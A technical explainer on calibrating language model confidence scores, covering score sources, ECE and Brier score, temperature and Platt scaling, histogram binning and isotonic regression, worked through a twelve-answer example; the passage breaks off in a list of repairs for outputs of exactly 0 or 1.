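# Histogram binning and isotonic regression for calibrating language model confidence

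## What does it mean to recalibrate a language model's confidence?

Recalibrating a language model's confidence means adjusting its confidence scores after training so that they match how often its answers are right. A model can give a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with each answer. If only 70% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, those scores are overconfident, and recalibration would lower them to about 0.7 without changing the answers.

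Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their predicted chance of rain. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49% (53%). Forecasts in that range were a little low, and a forecaster could have used the table to correct the next one by hand. A calibrator automates this correction with a function that maps a confidence score to a corrected probability. The function is fitted to a calibration set of held-out answers, with their scores, that somebody has already marked right or wrong. Fitting it requires only the scores and the marks, so it also works on a model whose internals are closed.

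### Where the score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own token probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) condense these into one score per answer in four ways, taking either the arithmetic or the geometric mean over either the whole response, including its reasoning, or the final answer alone. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Their product is 0.68, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean, is 0.88. Without the root, a long answer would score lower merely for being long. Scores from the final answer alone can be high even when the answer is wrong, because after faulty reasoning the wrong number may still be a near-certain next token. Ma and colleagues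 found that overconfidence was especially marked in these scores.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use a True/False self-check. They first sample an answer, then show the model the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True", usually divided by the total probability of "True" and "False" so that the two sum to one. When the prompt contained no worked examples, these scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%.

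Both methods require access to token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Two alternatives use only the model's text. The first is verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or digits in its reply. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and a script then extracts the number and discards anything outside the range from 0 to 1. The second is agreement among samples. If the model is asked the same question ten times and seven replies match the chosen answer, that answer's score is 0.7. This requires ten generations, and the score can take only ten different values.

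Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared such signals on the same multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, with sample agreement and verbal hedges such as "probably" in between. All of these signals are numbers between 0 and 1 (the hedges after a conversion), but the way they are produced doesn't guarantee that they match the chance of being right.

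### Marking answers right or wrong

To calibrate a language model's confidence, someone first labels each answer 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. The calibration method then doesn't have to deal with the tens of thousands of tokens the model chooses among, or with the many acceptable wordings a question may have. The labels can come from an exact match with a reference answer, a test for equivalent meaning, or a second language model acting as judge. The corrected probabilities estimate the chance that an answer passes the chosen test, which can differ from the chance that it is right if, for example, the judge is lenient.

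Once the answers are marked, the data are pairs of a score and a 0 or 1, and the problem is the same one the rain forecasters had. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish several definitions of calibration, some stricter than others, for classifiers with three or more classes, but these definitions are equivalent when there are only two outcomes.

Twelve invented answers, sorted by score, will serve as the running example.

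| Score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean confidence is 0.79, but seven of the twelve answers are right, an accuracy of 0.58. The scores are therefore too high by about 0.20 on average. They are still informative, since five of the six answers with the highest scores are right, compared with two of the six with the lowest.

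### Measuring the error

Write $S$ for the score and $Y$ for the label. The scores are perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 is little evidence of miscalibration, since a fifth of such answers should be wrong.

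Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Exact scores rarely repeat, so the usual estimate groups the answers into bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers and both quantities are averages within the bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-mass bins, meaning bins with the same number of answers in each. For the twelve answers, three bins of four will do. Their mean confidences are 0.605, 0.805 and 0.953 and their accuracies are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.355, 0.055 and 0.203, which average to an ECE of 0.20. Six bins of two would give 0.26 on the same data, so an ECE means little without its binning.

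The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. (Brier's original version sums over both outcomes and is twice as large; some papers still use it.) The twelve answers have a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than 0.25. The wrong answer with a confidence of 0.91 contributes more than a quarter of the total.

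### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score mixes two different faults, and a line of algebra separates them. Let $C$ be the true share of right answers among those with score $s$. The expected squared error at that score is

$$C(1-s)^2+(1-C)s^2=(s-C)^2+C(1-C).$$

Averaging over all scores gives

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{E\bigl[(S-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{E\bigl[C(1-C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

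The calibration loss is zero when every score equals the accuracy of the answers given that score. The refinement loss depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scores' level. It is zero if the answers sharing each score are all right or all wrong, and large if every score has a mixture. This split goes back to Sanders in 1963, but usage has since varied. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls the second term sharpness and uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts.

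Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement loss equals the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the scores. A calibrator receives only the score, so if two answers both have a score of 0.8, one right and one wrong, it must give them the same new score. Recalibration can therefore remove calibration loss but can never reduce refinement loss. A strictly increasing map leaves the refinement loss unchanged, while a map that sends different scores to one value can increase it.

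Replacing each of the twelve scores with the average of its bin of four makes scores repeat, which gives the sample a meaningful $C$. The Brier score becomes 0.244, of which 0.057 is calibration loss and 0.188 is refinement loss (the parts are rounded). A perfect correction of the three averaged scores would remove the calibration loss and leave the refinement loss.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

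Replacing every score with the base rate, 0.583, gives perfect calibration on these twelve answers. The ECE is zero because 58.3% of them are right. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, calls this the easiest way to calibrate any classifier. But the new scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check by hand, because all twelve are the same.

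The Brier score only partly exposes the trick. The constant scores 0.583 × 0.417 = 0.243, all of it refinement loss, while the raw scores earned 0.240. The two are nearly tied because the model's overconfidence almost cancels the benefit of its ability to rank its answers. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus the score of the base rate. Scores are therefore better than the constant when their discrimination exceeds their miscalibration. The three averaged groups just fail this test, with discrimination of 0.056 and miscalibration of 0.057. Recalibration makes such scores better than the constant, so a sensible test of a calibrator is whether it lowers the Brier score, with ECE as a secondary measure.

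### Maps with a formula

The standard corrections are parametric maps, which have a fixed formula and one to three fitted numbers. They mostly work on the log-odds of the score, $\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and return to a probability through the inverse function $\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$. In the form that Berta and colleagues give in *CalArena*:

- Temperature scaling: $g(s)=\sigma\bigl(\operatorname{logit}(s)/T\bigr)$
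- Platt scaling: $g(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$
- Beta scaling: $g(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c\bigr)$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$, and Platt scaling is beta scaling with $a=b$, so each method is a special case of the next. Some software applies Platt's formula to the score itself instead of its log-odds. This version does badly on overconfident scores, as Silva Filho and colleagues show, because its S-shaped curve pushes probabilities away from the middle when they need to move towards it.

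Fitting usually means choosing the numbers that minimise log loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome. On the twelve answers this yields a temperature of about 2.2. The top score drops from 0.99 to 0.89 and the Brier score falls to 0.21. But the four lowest scores end up between 0.51 and 0.59, although only one of those four answers is right. No temperature can bring them down to one half or below, because scores above one half have positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by a positive temperature.

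Platt scaling has a second number and can shift the whole curve. Its fit is $a\approx1.03$ and $b\approx-1.23$, which leaves the slope almost alone and moves everything down. The lowest score goes from 0.52 to 0.24, the highest only from 0.99 to 0.97, and the Brier score falls to 0.19. (Both Brier scores flatter the maps, since the same twelve answers served for fitting and for testing.)

A formula can work very well when its shape is right. Kadavath and colleagues studied a model that looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. But nobody knows the right shape in advance. Scores may be too high in the middle and too low at the top, or flat over a long stretch, and a formula with three parameters can fit only a limited range of shapes.

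### Letting the data set the shape

Histogram binning and isotonic regression are the two basic non-parametric methods. The name is slightly misleading because both have fitted numbers, often more than a parametric map has, but no formula ties those numbers together. Platt scaling, which is parametric, uses every answer in the calibration set to fit the same two numbers, so a batch of wrong answers at 0.95 also changes the correction at 0.55. In histogram binning, the corrected value at 0.55 comes only from answers with scores near 0.55. The data determine the shape of a non-parametric map, which can take almost any shape with enough data.

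Histogram binning requires someone to choose the number of bins, and isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Both methods also tend to need more labels. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) reports this limitation from both the literature and its own preliminary experiments.

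Among the twelve answers, the one at 0.58 is right and its neighbours at 0.63 and 0.69 are wrong. A map that followed the labels exactly would send 0.58 to 1 and 0.63 to 0. Its Brier score on these twelve answers would be zero, but it would be useless on new answers. A non-parametric calibrator therefore needs a rule for pooling neighbouring answers, and the methods differ mainly in this rule.

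## How does histogram binning work?

Histogram binning divides the range of confidence scores into intervals, called bins, and replaces each score with the fraction of calibration answers in its bin that were correct. If 60 of the 80 calibration answers in a bin are correct, every new answer whose score falls in that bin gets a corrected probability of 0.75.

*Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) introduced histogram binning to correct the scores of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each attribute of an example as separate evidence. Attributes usually overlap. For example, a charity may record both that someone gave last month and that they give often. These facts partly repeat each other, but naive Bayes counts both in full, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1, although they still rank examples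 well.

Zadrozny and Elkan tested binning on data from a charity mailing used in a 1998 data-mining contest. A letter cost $0.68, so it paid to write to someone only if the chance of a donation times the expected amount exceeded that. For a person expected to give $15, the break-even chance is about 4.5%. Only about 5% of people gave anything, so small errors in the level of the scores changed who got a letter. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted 95,412 training records by score and divided them into ten bins of equal size. On the test records, choosing recipients by the raw naive Bayes scores earned $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everybody. Choosing them by the binned scores earned $14,642. Binning also improved the Brier score (in Brier's original version) from 0.1011 to 0.0953. Giving everyone the base rate scored 0.0960, which is better than the raw scores but slightly worse than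 the binned ones.

In that experiment, Zadrozny and Elkan fitted the bins on the same records that had trained the classifier. They thought this was safe for naive Bayes, but for most learning methods they advised fitting the bins on separate data, because a model's scores on its own training examples look better than they should. For a language model, the calibration set of held-out answers provides this separate data.

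### The algorithm

1. Choose a number of bins $B$ and the edges between them, so that the intervals $I_1,\dots,I_B$ cover the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Put each calibration answer into the bin that contains its score.
3. In each bin, average the correctness labels.
4. For a new answer, find the bin that contains its score and output that bin's average.

As a formula, with $n_m$ calibration answers in bin $m$, the calibrator is

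$$g(s)=\theta_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i:\,s_i\in I_m}y_i\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ in } I_m.$$

The average is the constant $\theta$ that minimises the squared error $\sum(y_i-\theta)^2$ within the bin, so once the edges are fixed, no other choice of one value per bin gives a lower Brier score on the calibration set. The method doesn't use the exact scores after step 2, so answers with scores near opposite edges of a bin get the same output.

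Papers also call the grouping in an ECE estimate binning, but that estimate leaves the scores alone, whereas histogram binning replaces them.

### The twelve answers again

The three equal-mass bins used earlier to estimate the ECE had accuracies of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, and histogram binning outputs these values as the calibrated scores. If the bin edges lie halfway between neighbouring scores, at 0.715 and 0.89, a new score of 0.80 becomes 0.75 and a new score of 0.65 becomes 0.25. Temperature scaling could not lower the score of 0.65 below 0.5.

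Nothing in the method says that there should be three bins, and other numbers give quite different maps.

| Bins | Outputs, from lowest scores to highest | Brier score on the same answers | Brier score with each answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.243 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.83 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

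The six-bin map is absurd. It sends a score of 0.55 to 0.5 and a score of 0.65 to 0, then gives 1 to an answer at 0.85 and only 0.5 to one at 0.92. Each output rests on two labels, so one label changes it by half. Yet this map has the lowest Brier score on the answers that produced it. Splitting a bin can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. (Three bins do slightly worse than two here because they are not a subdivision of the two.)

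The last column of the table is a fairer test because it compares each answer's label with the average label of the *other* answers in its bin, so no answer helps to predict itself. In a bin of $m$ answers, this makes every error $m/(m-1)$ times as large, which is a factor of 2 for bins of two and 1.09 for a single bin of twelve. By this measure, two bins are the best choice and six are the worst. Even two bins score 0.260, which is worse than the 0.240 of the raw scores, which needed no fitting, so twelve labels are too few for histogram binning to help.

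More bins let the map distinguish between closer scores, but leave fewer labelled answers for estimating each bin's output. The best number of bins depends on how many labelled answers there are, but ten is a common default. Zadrozny and Elkan used it, as did Berta and colleagues in the *CalArena* benchmark.

The dips in the six-bin map also show that histogram binning can reorder answers. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out that no rule ties one bin's output to its neighbour's, so a higher score can get a lower corrected probability. If a model really is less accurate at 0.95 than at 0.90, binning can correct for it, but a map that must always rise can't. With two answers per bin, though, a dip is much more likely to be due to chance.

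### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes the two usual ways to place the bin edges. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins, which Zadrozny and Elkan used, each contain the same number of scores, so their edges are quantiles of the scores.

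The two methods give similar bins when scores are evenly spread, but language model scores often crowd near 1. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration answers score above 0.9. With ten equal-width bins, those 900 answers all fall into the top bin and get the same output, whether they scored 0.91 or 0.999. The other 100 are shared among nine bins, about eleven to a bin if they are evenly spread, so the outputs for those bins are much less precise. The standard error is at most 0.15 for an average of eleven labels and at most 0.017 for the top bin.

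Some equal-width bins may be empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a four-option multiple-choice test, where a good model's confidence is rarely below 0.25. The paper therefore measures expected calibration error (ECE) with bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

With ten equal-mass bins on the same 1,000 answers, each bin has 100 labels, so the standard error of its estimated accuracy is at most 0.05. Nine of the bins lie above 0.9, where most of the scores are. The remaining bin covers 0 to 0.9, so an answer with a score of 0.2 gets the same corrected probability as one with 0.85. This loses useful information when differences between low scores matter, for example when they are used to choose which answers go to a human.

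Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, compared the two kinds of bins on a data set of credit card defaults. Equal-width bins did well when judged by the error for a typical customer, since most customers fell into crowded bins. But the sparse bins had large errors, so equal-width binning failed the test that required every bin to be accurate at once.

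Equal-mass binning is also useful because its outputs depend only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, for instance, moves the scores and the bin edges together, so each bin keeps the same answers and the same average. The scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) applies equal-mass binning to uncertainty scores for GPT-3.5-turbo, where a higher score suggests a wrong answer, and fits the averages on half of a benchmark's answers. The method works unchanged because it doesn't require the calibrated confidence to rise with the score.

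Gupta and Ramdas place the bin edges exactly on calibration scores and leave the answers with those scores out of the averages. Their proof about the method relies on this. In the twelve-answer example, using the fifth and ninth answers as edges would change the three outputs to 0.25, 0.67 and 1. With hundreds of answers per bin, leaving one out hardly changes the average.

### Empty bins and smoothed averages

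An empty bin has no labels to average, but a new answer may still land in it. Berta and colleagues give such a bin the base rate of the whole calibration set, which can give a low-scoring answer a higher calibrated confidence than higher-scoring ones. With the twelve answers, ten equal-width bins leave the five bins below 0.5 empty, so a new answer with a score of 0.35 would get 0.58. An answer in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 would get only 0.5, and one in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 would get 0. Equal-mass bins avoid this because the lowest bin reaches down to 0 and always contains answers.

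A bin with two or three labels is nearly as bad as an empty one, and the average of those labels may be exactly 0 or 1. The six-bin map gives a probability of 0 to any new answer with a score near 0.65. If such an answer is right, its log loss is infinite.

Smoothing pulls these averages towards the middle. Zadrozny and Elkan discuss two formulas for the leaves of a decision tree, which have the same problem of small counts, and both work unchanged for bins. For a bin with $k$ right answers out of $n$, they are

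$$\text{Laplace: }\frac{k+1}{n+2},\qquad\qquad m\text{-estimate: }\frac{k+bm}{n+m},$$

where $b$ is the base rate and $m$ sets the strength of the pull. The Laplace correction amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each bin. It pulls every average towards one half, which Zadrozny and Elkan thought unreasonable when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The $m$-estimate adds $m$ imaginary answers of which a share $b$ are right, so it pulls towards the base rate. For an empty bin it gives exactly $b$, the value that Berta and colleagues use. Their rule is therefore the limiting case of this kind of smoothing.

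With $m=2$, the six-bin outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.29, 0.54 and 0.79. Zadrozny and Elkan suggest choosing $m$ so that $bm$ is about 10, which gave $m=200$ for the charity data. Here it would give $m\approx17$ and outputs from 0.52 to 0.63, which are nearly constant. That is reasonable for bins of two answers. In a bin of 1,000 answers, the same $m$ would move the average by less than 0.01.

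### When many answers have the same score

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of scores, which is often impossible with verbalized confidence because many of the scores are identical. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. Measuring confidence by agreement among ten samples causes the same problem, because it also gives only a few distinct scores.

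With ten equal-mass bins for Gemini's replies, the nine inner edges should lie at the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% points of the sorted scores. Only 31.6% of the scores are below 1, so the last six edges are all exactly 1.0, and the bins between them are empty.

Berta and colleagues merge edges that coincide, so every answer with the same score gets the same correction. In this case, merging leaves at most four of the ten bins the user asked for. The top bin holds about 70% of the answers, nearly all of them replies of "100", so its output will be close to 0.79.

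The alternative is to add a tiny random number to each score, so that no two are equal and each bin gets the same number of scores. Gupta and Ramdas describe this as breaking ties "arbitrarily but consistently", and their proofs need it when scores repeat. They mention noise as small as $10^{-20}$, which would be lost in double-precision arithmetic, where numbers near 1 carry about 16 digits. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) applies histogram binning to verbalized confidence and uses a default of $10^{-10}$. It also sets a minimum number of answers per bin, for example 50, and derives the number of bins from that.

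When one score is very common, random tie-breaking can give answers with the same stated confidence different corrected probabilities purely by chance. With 1,000 calibration answers, Gemini's 684 replies of "100" would be spread over about seven bins of 100 answers each. Each bin would estimate the same 79% accuracy from a different random sample, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the outputs might be 0.75 in one bin and 0.83 in the next. A new reply of "100" would then get one of these values at random. Merging the tied scores into one bin pools all 684 labels and reduces the standard error to 0.016. When scores are this concentrated, merging seems the better choice unless a proof requires equal bin sizes.

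When a model reports the same few confidence numbers most of the time, the simplest calibrator may be a table with one row per number. In Dai and Wang's study, GPT-5.2 reported "95" most often, and it was right 85% of the time when it did, so the row for 95 would read 0.85. The table is unreliable for numbers the model rarely reports. About 15% of GPT-5.2's replies were spread over 18 rarely used numbers, so a calibration set of 1,000 would have about eight labels for each, and neighbouring rare numbers would still have to share a bin.

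## How does isotonic regression work?

Isotonic regression corrects confidence scores with a function that never decreases as the score increases. Among all such functions, it uses the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. With the answers sorted so that $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, the problem is

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-g(s_i)\bigr)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(s_1)\le g(s_2)\le\dots\le g(s_n).$$

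Isotonic regression produces a step function. Each step, called a block, is a run of neighbouring scores that share one output, as in histogram binning, but the user doesn't choose the number of blocks or their edges. Both follow from the labels and the rule that outputs can't decrease as scores rise.

The rule assumes only that the scores rank answers correctly by their chance of being right, so the scores themselves can be much too high or too low.

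Isotonic regression predates machine learning. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, considered a series of experiments whose chances of success are unknown but come in a known order. Their examples were biological assays and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target. The observed success rates may break the order by chance, so they pooled neighbouring experiments that broke it, and repeated this until none did. They proved that this gives the maximum likelihood estimates, the ordered probabilities under which the observed results are most probable. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, credit Zadrozny and Elkan with first using the method to calibrate classifiers, in 2002, a year after their paper on binning.

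### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard algorithm is still the pooling procedure from 1955, now known as pool adjacent violators (PAV). *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) writes it out in full, and for unweighted answers it comes down to three steps:

1. Sort the answers by score and make each one its own block, with its label as the block's value.
2. If a block has a higher value than the next block, merge the two and average all their labels.
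3. Repeat step 2 until no block has a higher value than the next, then join neighbouring blocks with equal values.

When the left block's average exceeds the right block's, merging the two gives the smallest error the ordering constraint allows. Suppose the left block averages 1 and the right block averages 0. Raising the left output or lowering the right one would improve the fit, but the left output can't exceed the right one. The error is therefore smallest when the two outputs are equal, and the best common value is the average of all the labels in both blocks.

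On the twelve answers, working from the lowest score to the highest, the algorithm goes as follows.

| Score added | Label | Merges | Block values so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.58 | 1 | none | 0, 1 |
| 0.63 | 0 | 1 and 0 give 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 1/2 and 0 give 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |
| 0.74 | 1 | none | 0, 1/3, 1 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 1 and 0 give 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 1/2 |
| 0.83 | 1 | none | 0, 1/3, 1/2, 1 |
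| 0.87 | 1 | none | 0, 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 1 and 0 give 1/2, then 1 and 1/2 give 2/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 |
| 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 1, 1, 1 | the three equal values join | 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1 |

The wrong answer at 0.91 causes two merges. Pooling it with the answer at 0.87 gives 1/2, which is below the value of 1 at 0.83, so the algorithm merges that answer too. The final value is 2/3 because it is the average of the three labels (1, 1 and 0), not of the block values 1 and 1/2.

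The result has five blocks, holding 1, 3, 2, 3 and 3 answers. Its Brier score on these answers is 0.153, and no other non-decreasing map can do better. Temperature scaling scored 0.21 and Platt scaling 0.19. Histogram binning with six bins reached 0.125, but only with a map that decreases in places.

Each merge removes a block, so $n$ answers allow at most $n-1$ merges. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) gives the running time as proportional to $n$ if the scores are already sorted and to $n\log n$ if they must be sorted first, which is practical even for a million answers.

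A calibrator must give answers with identical scores the same output. The usual approach is to average their labels before fitting and treat the average as a single point, weighted by the number of tied answers. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) describes software that offers several ways to handle ties, but some are unsuitable here because they allow tied answers to receive different fitted values.

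### A formula for each output

The solution also has an explicit formula, which *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) traces to a 1972 book by Barlow and colleagues. Let $\bar y_{a:b}$ be the average label of the answers from position $a$ to position $b$. Then

$$g(s_i)=\max_{a\le i}\ \min_{b\ge i}\ \bar y_{a:b}.$$

For the sixth answer, which has a score of 0.78, we consider each starting point from the first answer to the sixth and find the end point, at the sixth answer or later, that gives the lowest average. The lowest averages are 1/3, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 0. The largest is 1/2, which matches PAV's output.

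The formula is slower to compute than PAV, but it makes it easy to see that changing a label from wrong to right never lowers any output, because it can't lower any of the averages. This is also true of a histogram with fixed bins, but the change affects only one bin, while in isotonic regression it can shift the edges of the blocks around it. For example, if the answer at 0.91 had been right, the last six answers would have formed a single block with an output of 1.

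### Bins that depend on the labels

Each block's output is the share of its answers in the calibration set that are right. For example, two of the three answers that received 2/3 are right. An ECE that groups answers by their output is therefore zero on the calibration set. This doesn't show that the map works, because any form of binning gives the same result, even with one answer per bin.

Isotonic regression's advantage over histogram binning is in how it places the bin edges. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, point out that it finds its blocks by minimising squared error, and that the number of blocks can grow with the calibration set. Blocks tend to be narrow where accuracy climbs steeply with the score and wide where it hardly changes. Minimising log loss would give the same fit, as Ayer and colleagues'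 result about maximum likelihood implies.

The order rule limits overfitting. In a 2023 paper, Berta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two types of forest apart, then calibrated it with two methods. Both started with one bin and split it repeatedly, but only one followed the order rule, which required the outputs to keep rising. Without the rule, log loss kept falling on the calibration set as the bins got finer, but eventually got worse on the test set. With the rule, the splitting stopped by itself at about the point where test loss was lowest, and the method reached a lower loss with fewer bins. The experiment used one data set, and smoothed averages instead of plain ones, so it shows how the rule can help but not how often it is enough to limit overfitting.

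With only twelve answers, isotonic regression overfits. The leave-one-out test used earlier for histogram binning requires refitting the staircase each time, because the blocks depend on the labels. In this test, the Brier score rises from 0.153 to 0.355, worse than the 0.240 of the raw scores and the 0.260 of two equal-mass bins. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) cites earlier reports that isotonic regression overfits more easily than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

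### The link to the ROC curve

The ROC curve is a standard plot of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Each point on the curve comes from accepting every answer whose score is above some threshold. The horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers accepted, and the vertical axis shows the share of right answers accepted. A good curve rises steeply because accepting only high-scoring answers includes many right answers and few wrong ones.

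Of the twelve answers, seven are right and five are wrong. A threshold just below 0.91 accepts three right answers and one wrong one. A threshold just below 0.83 is better because it accepts five right answers and the same wrong one. The first threshold lies in a dent in the ROC curve, and the curve's convex hull bridges such dents with straight lines.

Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil showed in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (2007) that PAV calibration is equivalent to constructing this hull. Each block is one straight segment of the hull. In the example, a block with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers is $W/5$ wide and $R/7$ high, so its slope is $\frac{R/7}{W/5}$. Multiplying the slope by 7/5, the overall odds of a right answer, gives $R/W$, the odds within the block. The block from 0.83 to 0.91 has a slope of 10/7, which gives odds of 2 to 1 and an output of 2/3.

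As the threshold falls, the curve passes through the blocks from the highest output to the lowest, so each segment is flatter than the one before. If two neighboring blocks are out of order, the curve gets steeper from one to the next, which creates a dent. Merging the two blocks replaces the dent with a straight line.

Berta and colleagues (2023) use a different graph in their proof. They plot the number of right answers among the $i$ lowest-scoring ones against $i$, then draw the highest convex curve that stays on or below all the points, like a string pulled tight from underneath. For the twelve answers, this curve has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 1), (6, 2), (9, 4) and (12, 7). The slopes between them, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, are the isotonic outputs. A change of axes that keeps straight lines straight turns the graph into the ROC curve, and the convex curve into its hull.

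Bridging the dents in the ROC curve increases the area under it, which is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, counting ties as one half. In the example, the area rises from 0.77 to 0.84. Berta and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression preserves or improves this measure of ranking, but that is certain only on the calibration set. If accuracy truly rises with the score, the true curve has no dents, and those in a sample are due to chance. Bridging them then discards some of the true ranking, and the gain won't carry over to new answers.

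### Outputs of exactly 0 or 1

In the running example, isotonic regression maps any score of 0.94 or more to exactly 1 because of three right answers, and a score of 0.52 to exactly 0 because of one wrong answer. Outputs of exactly 0 or 1 are common. Unless there are ties, the top output is 1 whenever the highest-scoring calibration answer is right, and the bottom output is 0 whenever the lowest-scoring one is wrong.

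The top block begins just after the highest-scoring wrong answer, so its average is 1 by construction. Collecting more labels doesn't make the block larger on average. If 90% of the answers near the top are right, it holds about nine answers on average, whether the calibration set has 500 answers or 50,000. Statisticians call this the spiking problem, and *Estimating a monotone trend* (2008) proposes two corrections for it in a setting motivated by global warming.

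For the Brier score, the problem fades in large samples because nine answers become a tiny share of the whole, but for log loss it persists at any sample size. A wrong answer with a corrected probability of 1 has an infinite log loss, and so does a right answer with a probability of 0. If the test set is as large as the calibration set, the highest-scoring wrong answer in the two sets together is equally likely to be in either. If it is in the test set, the map will usually give it a probability of 1, which makes the average log loss of the whole test set infinite.

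If we leave out each of the twelve answers in turn and fit isotonic regression to the other eleven, it predicts 0 for one right answer and 1 for one wrong answer. Without the right answer at 0.58, the three lowest-scoring answers (0.52, 0.63 and 0.69) are all wrong, so it predicts 0 for 0.58. Without the wrong answer at 0.91, every answer from 0.83 upwards is right, so it predicts 1 for 0.91. These two mistakes account for nearly half of the total squared error.

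There are several repairs:

- Clipping limits the outputs to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. It makes the log loss finite, but the limit is arbitrary and affects the result. A wrong answer costs 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999.
- Smoothing adds imaginary answers to each block, as it does for bins. Berta and colleagues use the Laplace correction in their 2023 experiments. It changes the five outputs above to 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80.
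- Venn-Abers prediction refits the staircase with the new answer included, once as right and once as wrong, and combines the two results.

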